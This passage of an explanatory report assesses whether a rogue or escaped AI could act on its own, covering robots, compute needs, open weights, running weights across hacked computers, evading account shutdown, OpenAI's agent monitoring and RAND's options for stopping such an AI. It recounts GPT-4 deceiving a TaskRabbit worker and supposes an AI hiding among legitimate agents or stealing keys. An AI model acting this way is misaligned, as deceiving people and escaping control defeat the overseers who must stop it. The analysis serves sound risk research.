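Speed is another problem. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while the language models tested could produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The usual solution is to let the language model decide what to do and a faster controller handle the joints. A language model can also write a program in advance. Programs developed with Claude Opus 5.5 ran without the model and succeeded in 221 of 240 trials on real robot arms, across eight tasks,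 according to EconoTimes (*Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials*, 2026).

Anthropic's experiments with a robot dog show how quickly this kind of programming has improved. In *Project Fetch* (2025), eight Anthropic employees with little robotics experience formed two teams and tried to program the robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. On the tasks that both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long, although its arithmetic mistake sent the robot charging towards the other team's table. The experiment had only two small teams and lasted a single day, so it can't measure the advantage precisely.

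In June 2026 Ilie, Freeman and Troy described a repeat of the experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked almost alone. It took under 10 minutes to complete the four tasks that both human teams had finished, including connecting to the robot's camera. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Opus 4.7 could get behind the ball and knock it towards the start, but couldn't control it well enough to fetch it. Anthropic hadn't made a special effort to train the model for robotics, so these skills came from general improvement.

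Customers pay for models that can write code and interpret pictures, and those abilities now help models operate machines. A stolen or escaped copy would keep much of that skill, but it would still have to get hold of a robot.

### Demonstrations, pilots and paid work

A good video of a robot may show the best of many attempts, so it is weak evidence that the robot can do a job every day. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Argon model taught a humanoid to play cornhole, a beanbag-throwing game. GEN-1.5, a model from the American start-up Generalist, can learn a new task from a single demonstration. Both are useful demonstrations of learning, but nobody was relying on the result.

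Companies are testing robots in real workplaces under close supervision. The robotics company Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months, loading more than 90,000 metal parts. Their total running time was about 1,250 hours, less than one full-time employee works in a year. Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that Tesla's Optimus humanoids weren't yet doing much useful work in the company's factories. Chinese makers are putting robots on trial factory lines.

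Some robots already do commercial work. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader in Utah that scoops up material and fills a dump truck with nobody inside the loader. After working with the company's models for four days, one partner got its robot to smooth the edges of spacers, small parts used to build the same robot. But people still collect demonstrations, test the robot and choose what to teach it next. Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026) reports that the company had no revenue in late October, although it was in talks with investors at a valuation of about $20 billion. Investors clearly expect customers to want this technology, even if few are paying for it yet.

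The human help a robot receives can be hard to see. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 home robot, NEO, in October 2025, it planned to have remote operators take over chores the robot couldn't do. Companies rarely publish how often operators step in, so the 92% figure from the laundry is unusually informative. Remote control also matters for a rogue AI, because software might be able to operate a robot that a person can operate over the Internet.

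Estimates of how many humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three counts. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports one from the research firm IDC, and *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao Yifan, 2026) gives the highest.

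| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 |
| China's Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000, from Chinese makers alone |
| Head of a Chinese industry body | More than 40,000, from China alone |

Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, supply about three quarters of the humanoid robot market. Shipments grew by nearly 300% in a year according to Counterpoint, and by 432% according to IDC. But the robots shipped aren't necessarily doing practical work, since laboratories and entertainers buy them too.

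### Can robots learn dexterity from video?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, argued in a September 2025 essay that today's humanoids won't become dexterous by watching people:

1. Skilled hands depend on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and a person with numb fingertips struggles to light a match even while looking straight at it.
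2. Video records where hands go, but not what they feel or how hard they press.
3. Machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had spent decades learning how to capture and prepare that data. They have no comparable tradition for touch.
4. So video lacks information that a robot needs, and collecting more of it won't help.

The reply from the robot companies is that more data has kept helping. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that robot models become able to learn from human video as they grow. Generalist had published a similar result the month before for a model trained on 270,000 hours of physical handling. In August 2026 Dyna Robotics announced a model trained on more than a million hours of video from cameras that people wore, and claimed that its performance followed a scaling law. A common form of such a law is:

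error = floor + a × D^(−b)

D is the amount of data, and a and b are constants that researchers measure. If b is 0.25, for example, 16 times as much data halves the part of the error above the floor. The companies have evidence that this part shrinks. Brooks is in effect claiming that the floor is high for video alone, because no amount of video records the missing sense. Falling error can't refute that claim until the robots reach the level of skill he has in mind.

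Figure's home trials count against the strongest version of Brooks's argument. Figure's model completed 56% of trials with its data on human behaviour and 9% without it, so robots evidently learn a great deal from recordings of people. But a robot can handle towels and bedclothes even with a clumsy grip. Brooks's argument looks more convincing for precise work, where Astra did worst. Even there, DM0.5 inserted the tubes in 59% of attempts, and RoboDojo's models rely on cameras. Those tubes were simulated, though, which avoids some of the difficulty of real contact.

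Even if Brooks is right, engineers can give robots a sense of touch. Zhou and colleagues found that Astra could use readings from touch sensors to correct its movements. Better sensors and a large collection of touch data would cost a lot and might take many years, but no known law of physics rules them out.

### Wear, batteries and safety near people

Unlike software, robots wear out. At the BMW plant, the forearm of Figure's robot failed more often than any other part, because it packs motors, wiring and joints into a small space. Most humanoids also need frequent charging. Unitree's G1, the robot that Artificial Analysis simulated, runs for about two hours on a battery. A factory can buy spare batteries and hire mechanics, but a rogue AI would need people or other robots to change the batteries and make repairs. Many robots also depend on models running in distant data centres, and some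 of Physical Intelligence's partners had trouble with their network connections.

Larger walking robots are more dangerous, as Brooks also warned. If you double a robot's height, width and depth, it weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it hits the ground with 16 times the energy. Training robots in the real world carries similar risks, as it did with driverless cars. Zhang and colleagues preferred simulation partly because unsafe movements had damaged their equipment.

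A robot can also be dangerous because it misunderstands its surroundings. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in everyday situations, both in text and through a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but when Haiku 5.5 controlled the robot, it brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The tests were meant to provoke failures, so they don't show how often this would happen in a home, but they suggest that a model's good behaviour in conversation may not carry over to controlling a robot.

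These dangers slow down companies that have to protect customers and obey the law, but they would be much less of an obstacle to an AI that didn't mind hurting people. Such an AI might be able to use robots too dangerous for any company to sell, provided the robots lasted long enough to be useful.

### Does an AI need its own body?

An AI without a body can often get people to act for it. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers had helped the model, but it didn't need a body to deceive the worker. In a later Anthropic experiment, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office, and people did the physical work.

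AI agents can also act physically through connected machines. An agent that can work out how to use an unfamiliar robot dog in minutes might do the same with a warehouse crane or a driverless loader. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories at the end of 2024, far more than all the humanoids ever built. But most of them repeat a few movements in a fixed place, and technicians have to feed them parts and repair them.

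How much a body matters therefore depends on what the AI wants. An AI that wanted to control a company or a government could keep paying people to do the work, and many of them might not know that they were working for an AI. An AI that wanted to do without people altogether would have a much harder problem, because its hardware would eventually fail unless it could replace everyone who mines copper, repairs chip-making machines and keeps power stations running.

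### How many robots would it take?

Nobody knows how many workers such an AI would have to replace. It wouldn't need farms or hospitals, but it would need chips and electricity, which depend on long supply chains. Suppose it could manage with the work of 10 million skilled people. That is probably low, since the International Energy Agency counts more than 65 million jobs in energy alone, although many of those serve needs an AI wouldn't have.

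The number of workers that one robot replaces is roughly:

(robot's hours per year ÷ worker's hours per year) × relative speed × share of the job it can do

A person works about 2,000 hours a year. If a robot works 7,000 hours, or about 19 a day, at half a person's speed and can do 20% of a skilled job without help, it replaces 3.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 of a worker. Figure's robots worked far fewer hours than that at BMW. The 20% is a guess, and a generous one, because robots can't yet reliably load a dishwasher.

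If Chinese makers shipped as many humanoids in the second half of 2026 as the highest count for the first half, they would ship about 80,000 this year. Rounding up to include other makers and earlier years gives a total of about 100,000 robots.

| Ability of each robot | Workers it replaces | Workers that 100,000 robots replace | Shortfall against 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the job at half speed | 0.35 | 35,000 | About 290 times |
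| The whole job at half speed | 1.75 | 175,000 | About 57 times |
| The whole job at human speed | 3.5 | 350,000 | About 29 times |

So today's humanoids are too few by a factor of nearly 300, and even with perfect software they would be too few by a factor of about 30. The estimate leaves out fixed industrial robots, which already do some factory work, and assumes that every humanoid is available, undamaged and controlled by the same AI.

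The gap could close faster than it seems. About 5.7 million robots could replace 10 million workers if they did the whole job at half speed. If shipments doubled every year from 80,000, total shipments would pass 5.7 million in 2032. If they quadrupled every year, which is about the growth rate in Counterpoint's figures, the total would pass 5.7 million in 2029. But growth that fast is much easier from a small base, and old robots would be wearing out in the meantime. People have also been predicting household robots for decades. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a Wall Street analyst who in 1983 expected the real market to arrive within ten years.

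## Are agents becoming less dependent on data centres and their owners?

Until robots can run power stations and chip plants, AI agents will depend on the people who run them. Agents also need computers to run on, which somebody has to pay for. Companies have made agents much less likely to stop when a server breaks or a customer closes a laptop, but have done little to help an agent carry on after its owner decides to stop it. The main exception is that anyone can now download a model that is only a few months behind the best.

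### What a running agent needs

| Need | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|
| Chips | The data centre that houses them and, over several years, chip makers and governments that control exports |
| Electricity | The power company, or whoever owns the generators on the site |
| Cooling | The data centre, or the company that supplies its water |
| Network connection | The data centre or its Internet provider |
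| An account | The cloud company, or the developer that sells access to the model |
| Money | The bank, or the customer who pays the bill |
| Maintenance | The technicians and their employers |

The account is usually the easiest of these to withdraw, because a cloud company can close one account without disturbing anyone else, while cutting the power to a building affects every customer in it. An AI can't sign a contract in its own right, so a person or company has to hold the account, and the police can question them. Governments can also order most of the people in the table to act. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which considers how to stop AI development worldwide, notes that the same mechanisms could restrict particular dangerous activities.

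But someone first has to notice that something is wrong and identify the machines involved. Until then, an AI whose account looks honest keeps everything listed in the table.

### One copy and a million

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold its weights in fast memory. The space they take up is:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight accelerators, the chips that run AI models, has 1,536 gigabytes of memory if each accelerator has 192. So the whole model fits in one server, with about 500 gigabytes left for the conversations it is handling.

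Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is larger. It has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, on the Chinese technology site IT Home). The compressed version just fits in the same server, while the full version needs four servers.

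A catastrophe of the kind Karnofsky describes would take far more than one server. Suppose a server can run 100 agents at once, uses 12 kilowatts, and costs $32 an hour to rent, or $4 per accelerator. These are round numbers, and the number of agents per server could easily be several times higher or lower.

| Agents at once | Servers | Power | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 12 kilowatts | $280,000 |
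| 1 million | 10,000 | 120 megawatts | $2.8 billion |
| 300 million | 3 million | 36 gigawatts | $840 billion |

At these prices an agent costs about $2,800 a year, so one that did the work of a skilled employee could easily pay for itself. Finding enough servers would be harder. One server is easy to hide among millions of others, but 10,000 would make the AI an important customer, and its suppliers would want to know who it was. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would use about as much electricity as the United Kingdom. If Li and Bye's estimate is right, they would also need most of the AI hardware the world produces in two years.

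### What businesses buy after an outage

Businesses depend on data centres too, and outages disrupted many of them in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) describes a week of failures that began on 11 November, when Microsoft's email and workplace tools stopped working around the world. More than 450 million people couldn't send or receive email, according to *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026). Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had been rolling out since the summer.

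Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. On 16 November a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed customers' payments. The next day Apple and the hotel company Marriott had problems, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network for classified information.

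The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. AI may have contributed indirectly, because AI tools are finding so many security flaws that organisations are rushing to install fixes, and these can cause faults. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that the NSA's systems had failed to restart after such a fix. Microsoft said that AI hadn't caused its outage.

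These failures were accidents, and businesses can buy protection against accidents. McMillan reports that firms specialising in security incidents had so much work that they were turning customers away. Businesses also commonly buy failover between cloud providers. A company keeps copies of its software with two providers, and a monitoring program checks every few seconds whether the first is responding. If it isn't, the program sends customers to the second.

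If each provider is unavailable 0.1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both are unavailable for:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 of the time

If two cloud providers are each down for nearly nine hours a year and fail independently, an agent that can run on either loses only about 32 seconds a year. In practice, failures are often connected because providers may use the same software or power grid. An airline with two cloud providers still can't fly when the aviation authority's network is down.

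AI companies use similar precautions. Claude is available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic. Vox points out that Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so a fire in one building wouldn't stop them. But Anthropic could still withdraw Claude from all three clouds, and a customer with a backup account could stop an agent by closing both accounts. Failover would help a rogue AI only if its owners didn't know about the second copy or couldn't agree to shut it down.

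Some organisations run models on their own premises instead, often to keep sensitive data private. Google, for example, has offered its Gemini models for use in customers' own data centres since 2025. If a bank runs an agent on its own servers, a cloud company can't switch the agent off, but the bank's staff can.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI put its flagship model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in November. Moonshot can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

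*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as a given open model on a general index of ability. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

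Other measurements give longer lags. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months. Barry puts the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity, the skill an AI would need to break into other people's servers (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The longer figure is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work. On Agent Arena, which judges models by what happens when people use them as agents, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked only 13th.

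Open models are good enough for much paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say two of them can do many of the programming and agent tasks that built Anthropic's business. Fireworks, a company that runs models for other businesses, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day.

Open-weight models are the clearest way AI is becoming less dependent on its makers. An open model doesn't have to steal its own weights, because copies are already outside its developer's control, and people can remove its safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. The US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). But an open model still needs a server, electricity and an account. If it went rogue, it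 would also face people using closed models several months ahead of it, some of which the public has never seen.

### Phones, laptops and hacked computers

Some models need no data centre. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. A model with four billion weights takes up two gigabytes at half a byte per weight, while Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 700 times as much.

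Speed is a problem as well as space. To produce each token, a computer has to read the weights that the model uses for it, so a single conversation can't go faster than this:

tokens per second = memory speed ÷ size of the weights used per token

Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its weights, or 52 gigabytes in compressed form, to produce each token. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second would produce fewer than two tokens a second, even if it had room for the whole model. Eight accelerators that each read eight terabytes a second could in theory produce about 1,200 tokens a second.

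A rogue AI might instead spread its weights over many hacked computers. If each had 16 gigabytes to spare, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need 88 of them. Every token would have to pass through the whole chain of computers, which would take 4.4 seconds at a twentieth of a second per computer, so a reply of 1,000 tokens would take over an hour. The chain could raise its total output by working on many conversations at once, but each agent would still be very slow. The AI would also need backup computers, because the owners of the hacked ones would keep switching them off.

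Sotala's estimate of 12,000 copies on hacked computers therefore looks too high for today's largest models, at least on machines like these, but it could be too low for small ones. Small models keep improving, so a laptop may eventually run one as capable as today's best.

### Power stations at data centres

Data-centre companies are also building their own power supplies, mainly because a connection to the grid can take years. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, installed gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis. A site like that can keep running through a blackout, and the local power company can't switch it off. But the turbines depend on gas deliveries from outside, and xAI decides whether they run. An AI would gain from this only if it controlled the site or had the support of the people who did.

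### Bigger clusters and guarded weights

Other trends are making agents more dependent. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. A few companies own much of the new hardware, and with so many customers waiting, they have little reason to leave any of it idle. A rogue AI would therefore have to outbid businesses for chips or take chips that someone would notice were missing.

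The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML knows how to build. If production stopped, the chips already in use would keep working, but an AI couldn't replace them as they failed.

Companies also guard the weights of their best models, so customers have to send each request to the developer or one of its partners and pay by the token. This gives the provider a record of how much an agent is doing and a simple way to cut it off.

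Websites can identify some agents too. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, ChatGPT's agent digitally signs every request it sends to a website, so the site can check that the request came from OpenAI. An escaped copy of the model wouldn't have the key needed to sign requests. If websites came to expect a signature from every agent, the copy would have to pose as a person or steal another agent's key.

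### OpenAI's always-on agents

OpenAI's newest agents, launched as Dots on 29 September 2026, are more persistent than earlier ones but just as dependent on the company. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that each agent has its own computer in the cloud, which its user can open at any time to see what the agent is doing. The agents run on GPT-6 Astra and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. With permission, they can also work on the user's laptop.

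Agents had been moving in this direction for over a year. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described an agent with a virtual computer that carried out one request from start to finish. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* reported that the company's later workspace agents could run on a schedule and keep working while the user was away.

With Dots, a user sets a goal and the agent pursues it without step-by-step directions, sending questions and progress reports. It learns the user's preferences from feedback. The user can start a project in ChatGPT and pass it to colleagues in Slack, a workplace messaging program, without explaining it again. At OpenAI, the agents start investigating a software bug as soon as somebody reports it in Slack.

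An agent with no assigned task looks for ways to help. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, his agent found the omission, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

OpenAI limits what the agents can do alone. While an agent is looking for work, it can read the user's apps but can't send messages or change anything. Any action that could affect the user's accounts or share information has to pass an automatic review. A separate monitoring system can pause or stop an agent if it detects a safety problem.

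OpenAI also previewed specialist versions for employers. Each does one job, such as processing invoices, and has its own identity and credentials instead of using an employee's. OpenAI's engineers help early customers define what each agent is responsible for. Microsoft is working with OpenAI to let employers manage the agents through Agent 365, Microsoft's system of security controls.

An agent that uses an employee's password may stop working when that person leaves, while one with its own credentials can keep working for years. Separate credentials also make the agent easier to stop, because its actions appear in the records under its own name and the employer can cancel its access without locking anyone else out.

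None of this makes the agents less dependent on OpenAI, which supplies the model, the cloud computer and the monitoring. The company also decides which model they use. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that the agents launched on the existing model because OpenAI had delayed a newer one, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns less than a day earlier. Meta's rival agent, Muse, also runs on a dedicated cloud computer.

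The greater risk is from the kind of AI described in Karnofsky's appendix, which stays where it is and pretends to work honestly. These always-on agents with their own credentials would give it good cover, because they have legitimate reasons to be active at three in the morning, to read a company's files and perhaps to arrange payments.

### Could anyone stop an AI that had spread worldwide?

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the think tank RAND, considers three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice if all these controls had failed. It finds that none is likely to work reliably.

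The most extreme is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics on the ground. But the walls of a building weaken the pulse, and those of a large data centre might block much of it. The strongest part covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, and the world has about 150 million square kilometres of land. Hitting a tenth of it would take:

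0.1 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and fire back. The pulses would also damage the power grids and computers that people would need to fight the AI.

Shutting down the Internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. Vermeer thinks the most practical target might be the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. It relies on 13 root servers, and nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based in the United States. But other computers store copies of the addresses, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

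Cutting physical connections would be harder still, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the most important cables would disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through by other routes. An Internet shutdown also wouldn't delete the AI, and people would have to search for it without the Internet.

Governments could also release other AI programs against a rogue AI. One kind would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed, while another would find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer considers this more promising than the other options but highly speculative, since people might lose control of these programs too. The programs would have a big advantage in computing power, because their owners could give them whole data centres while the rogue AI would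 have to use whatever chips it could find.

The findings are bleak partly because Vermeer assumes the worst case, in which an AI is spreading around the world and can survive without human maintainers. Evaluators have found that models are getting better at the individual steps needed to copy themselves and stay online without help, but the copies would still run on hardware that people maintain.

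The study also leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. Vermeer suggests that these would probably be better wherever people know which sites to target. People would have a good chance of finding a million agents on 10,000 servers, which would leave records of rent, electricity use and network traffic. A few copies on scattered servers would be much harder to find, though they could do much less. An AI that grew slowly from a few copies to many would be a difficult case, because each account would look like an ordinary customer's. Finding it would depend on cloud companies checking who was behind accounts that paid their bills on time.

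## Do agents' abilities sit in the weights or in the software around them?

An AI that escaped from its developer might take only a copy of its weights and lose everything the company's servers had supplied. In programming, where researchers have measured this most often, most of the ability of leading models is in the weights, and they need only a very simple harness to use it. An escaped copy would find it much harder to replace private data and permission to use other people's systems than to replace the harness.

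### What a copy of the weights would keep

Suppose an agent pays the bills for a furniture company. It checks each invoice against an order, keeps track of which suppliers have agreed to be paid later, and sends payments from the company's bank account. If somebody steals the model's weights, the copy can still spot a wrong total on an invoice, but it won't have the record of supplier agreements or access to the bank account.

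Letta, which makes memory software, describes an agent as weights plus context, so two copies of one model can know and do quite different things if their contexts differ. An agent used for real work also needs permissions, and its developer adds safeguards.

| Component | Where it sits | Could an escaped copy rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skills, such as programming | Mostly in the weights, with some in written instructions | It keeps what is in the weights and can rewrite general instructions |
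| Tool use | The weights choose and call tools, and the harness runs them | Easily for common tools such as a command line, but not for a company's private services |
| Planning | Mostly in the weights, though some harnesses add to-do lists or helper agents | Easily |
| Context management | The harness stores and shortens the transcript, and training teaches the model to work with it | Easily, perhaps with some loss of quality |
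| Stored memories | Files and databases, usually on a company's servers | No, unless it copied them before it left |
| Permissions | Accounts, passwords and keys that the company or its customers control | Only by stealing them or persuading someone to grant new ones |
| Safeguards | Refusals in the weights, and monitoring and filters on the servers | It loses the monitoring and filters, and a rogue AI wouldn't want them back |

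### The same model in different harnesses

Researchers can measure what a harness adds by running the same model in several harnesses. Many use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source software that an agent has to fix. In July 2025 the benchmark's makers announced that mini-SWE-agent, a 100-line harness that gives the model little more than a command line, had scored 65%. SWE-bench's website now compares models in this harness by default.

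Commercial harnesses don't seem to supply much of an agent's ability. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent and in two fuller products, Claude Code and OpenCode. An agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time, so they also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the result of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

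One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese model, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on a larger set of tasks. In 34 of its attempts in OpenCode, the model's reply reached the length limit and OpenCode didn't ask it to continue. All but one of those attempts failed because the harness cut the model off partway through its work, not because the model had become worse at programming.

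Later results also favour simple harnesses. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models in three more elaborate harnesses. None of the 12 combinations beat the same model in the simpler mini-SWE-agent, and five were clearly worse. The choice of harness usually affects token use much more than success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times between harnesses, but success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points.

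METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found much the same on longer tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's own harnesses, including a plain loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in this loop in 50.7% of resamplings of the data, effectively a tie. GPT-5 seemed slightly worse in Codex, though the difference could be due to chance. At the end of many runs, it offered further help to a user who didn't exist. Claude Code and Codex are designed for people who check on the agent as it works, and METR's tests have no such person.

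### When the harness makes a big difference

Scores on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, can depend heavily on the software around the model. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, a harness built by the Princeton researchers who ran the test, and 78% in Claude Code. The Claude Code score rose to 95% after the researchers corrected their grading. But an earlier model, Opus 4.1, had scored almost ten points higher in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code.

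In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared three models on a corrected, 39-task version of the test. The models' reasoning settings differed between some runs.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Its developer's harness | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% (Codex) | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |

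On the corrected test, Opus 4.5 was about eight points better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, so much of the original 36-point gap probably came from faults in the test or in how the researchers had set up the harness. GPT-5.4 did badly in CORE-Agent partly because it read answers from pictures of graphs in 56% of runs there, compared with 1% in Codex. When a model did this after giving up on the paper's code, it was right only about half the time.

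For every task, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded with at least one harness. Some of that may be luck, since trying several harnesses gives a model more chances to succeed. But it suggests that the models already had the necessary skills, and that the harness affected whether they chose a method that worked.

A harness that suits one company's models may not suit another's. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks. On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better in a harness called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's did better in one called SeeAct. Harnesses designed for a particular job also had an advantage over general-purpose ones. On a short version of SWE-bench Verified, one of these did better in 11 of 12 comparisons.

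This makes it hard to say which model is best. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed data from the same leaderboard using a measure of the form:

reliability = real differences ÷ (real differences + noise)

Rankings of model and harness combinations had a reliability of at least 0.935 on every benchmark. When the models were ranked alone, an advantage that a model had in only one harness counted as noise, and reliability fell as low as 0.148. Even unlimited extra tasks would have raised that figure only to 0.153, because more tasks in the same harnesses don't show how a model would do in a new one.

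The newest models can still depend on their harness. On Snorkel AI's test of building financial models in spreadsheets, GPT-6 Astra passed 15.8% of the time in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT.

### Two settings that tripled a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. An agent must work out how each game behaves, and it scores higher if it uses fewer moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. When the transcript grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

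After OpenAI began keeping the model's reasoning and compacting old messages instead of dropping them, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced only about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, and its products also give them that access. The official harness removed it, though the model had learned to rely on it, so the result doesn't mean that software outside the model supplied two thirds of its ability. Such settings do make it harder to compare companies. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts the difference as long as companies report their settings and costs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

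GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, needed much less help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored up to 62.7% in a standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score had been 7.8%. With OpenAI's context features, Astra reached 99.9%. Those features made the most difference at low reasoning effort, where they raised its score from 17.5% to 98.0%.

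An escaped copy could reproduce both settings without much trouble. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning, so customers need its servers to store it. Anyone running the weights directly would have the reasoning as ordinary text. They could save it in a file and ask the model to summarise it when it grew too long.

### How much can a finished model gain without retraining?

In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues made an early estimate of such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques such as better prompts, access to tools, and choosing the best of several answers. To compare techniques tested on different tasks, they asked how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement:

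gain = training compute needed to match the improved score ÷ training compute actually used

A gain of five means the technique helped as much as training the model with five times the computing power. Davidson and colleagues concluded that many cheap techniques helped as much as training with several times the original computing power. Their estimate also covers fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that changes the weights, so it doesn't measure harnesses alone.

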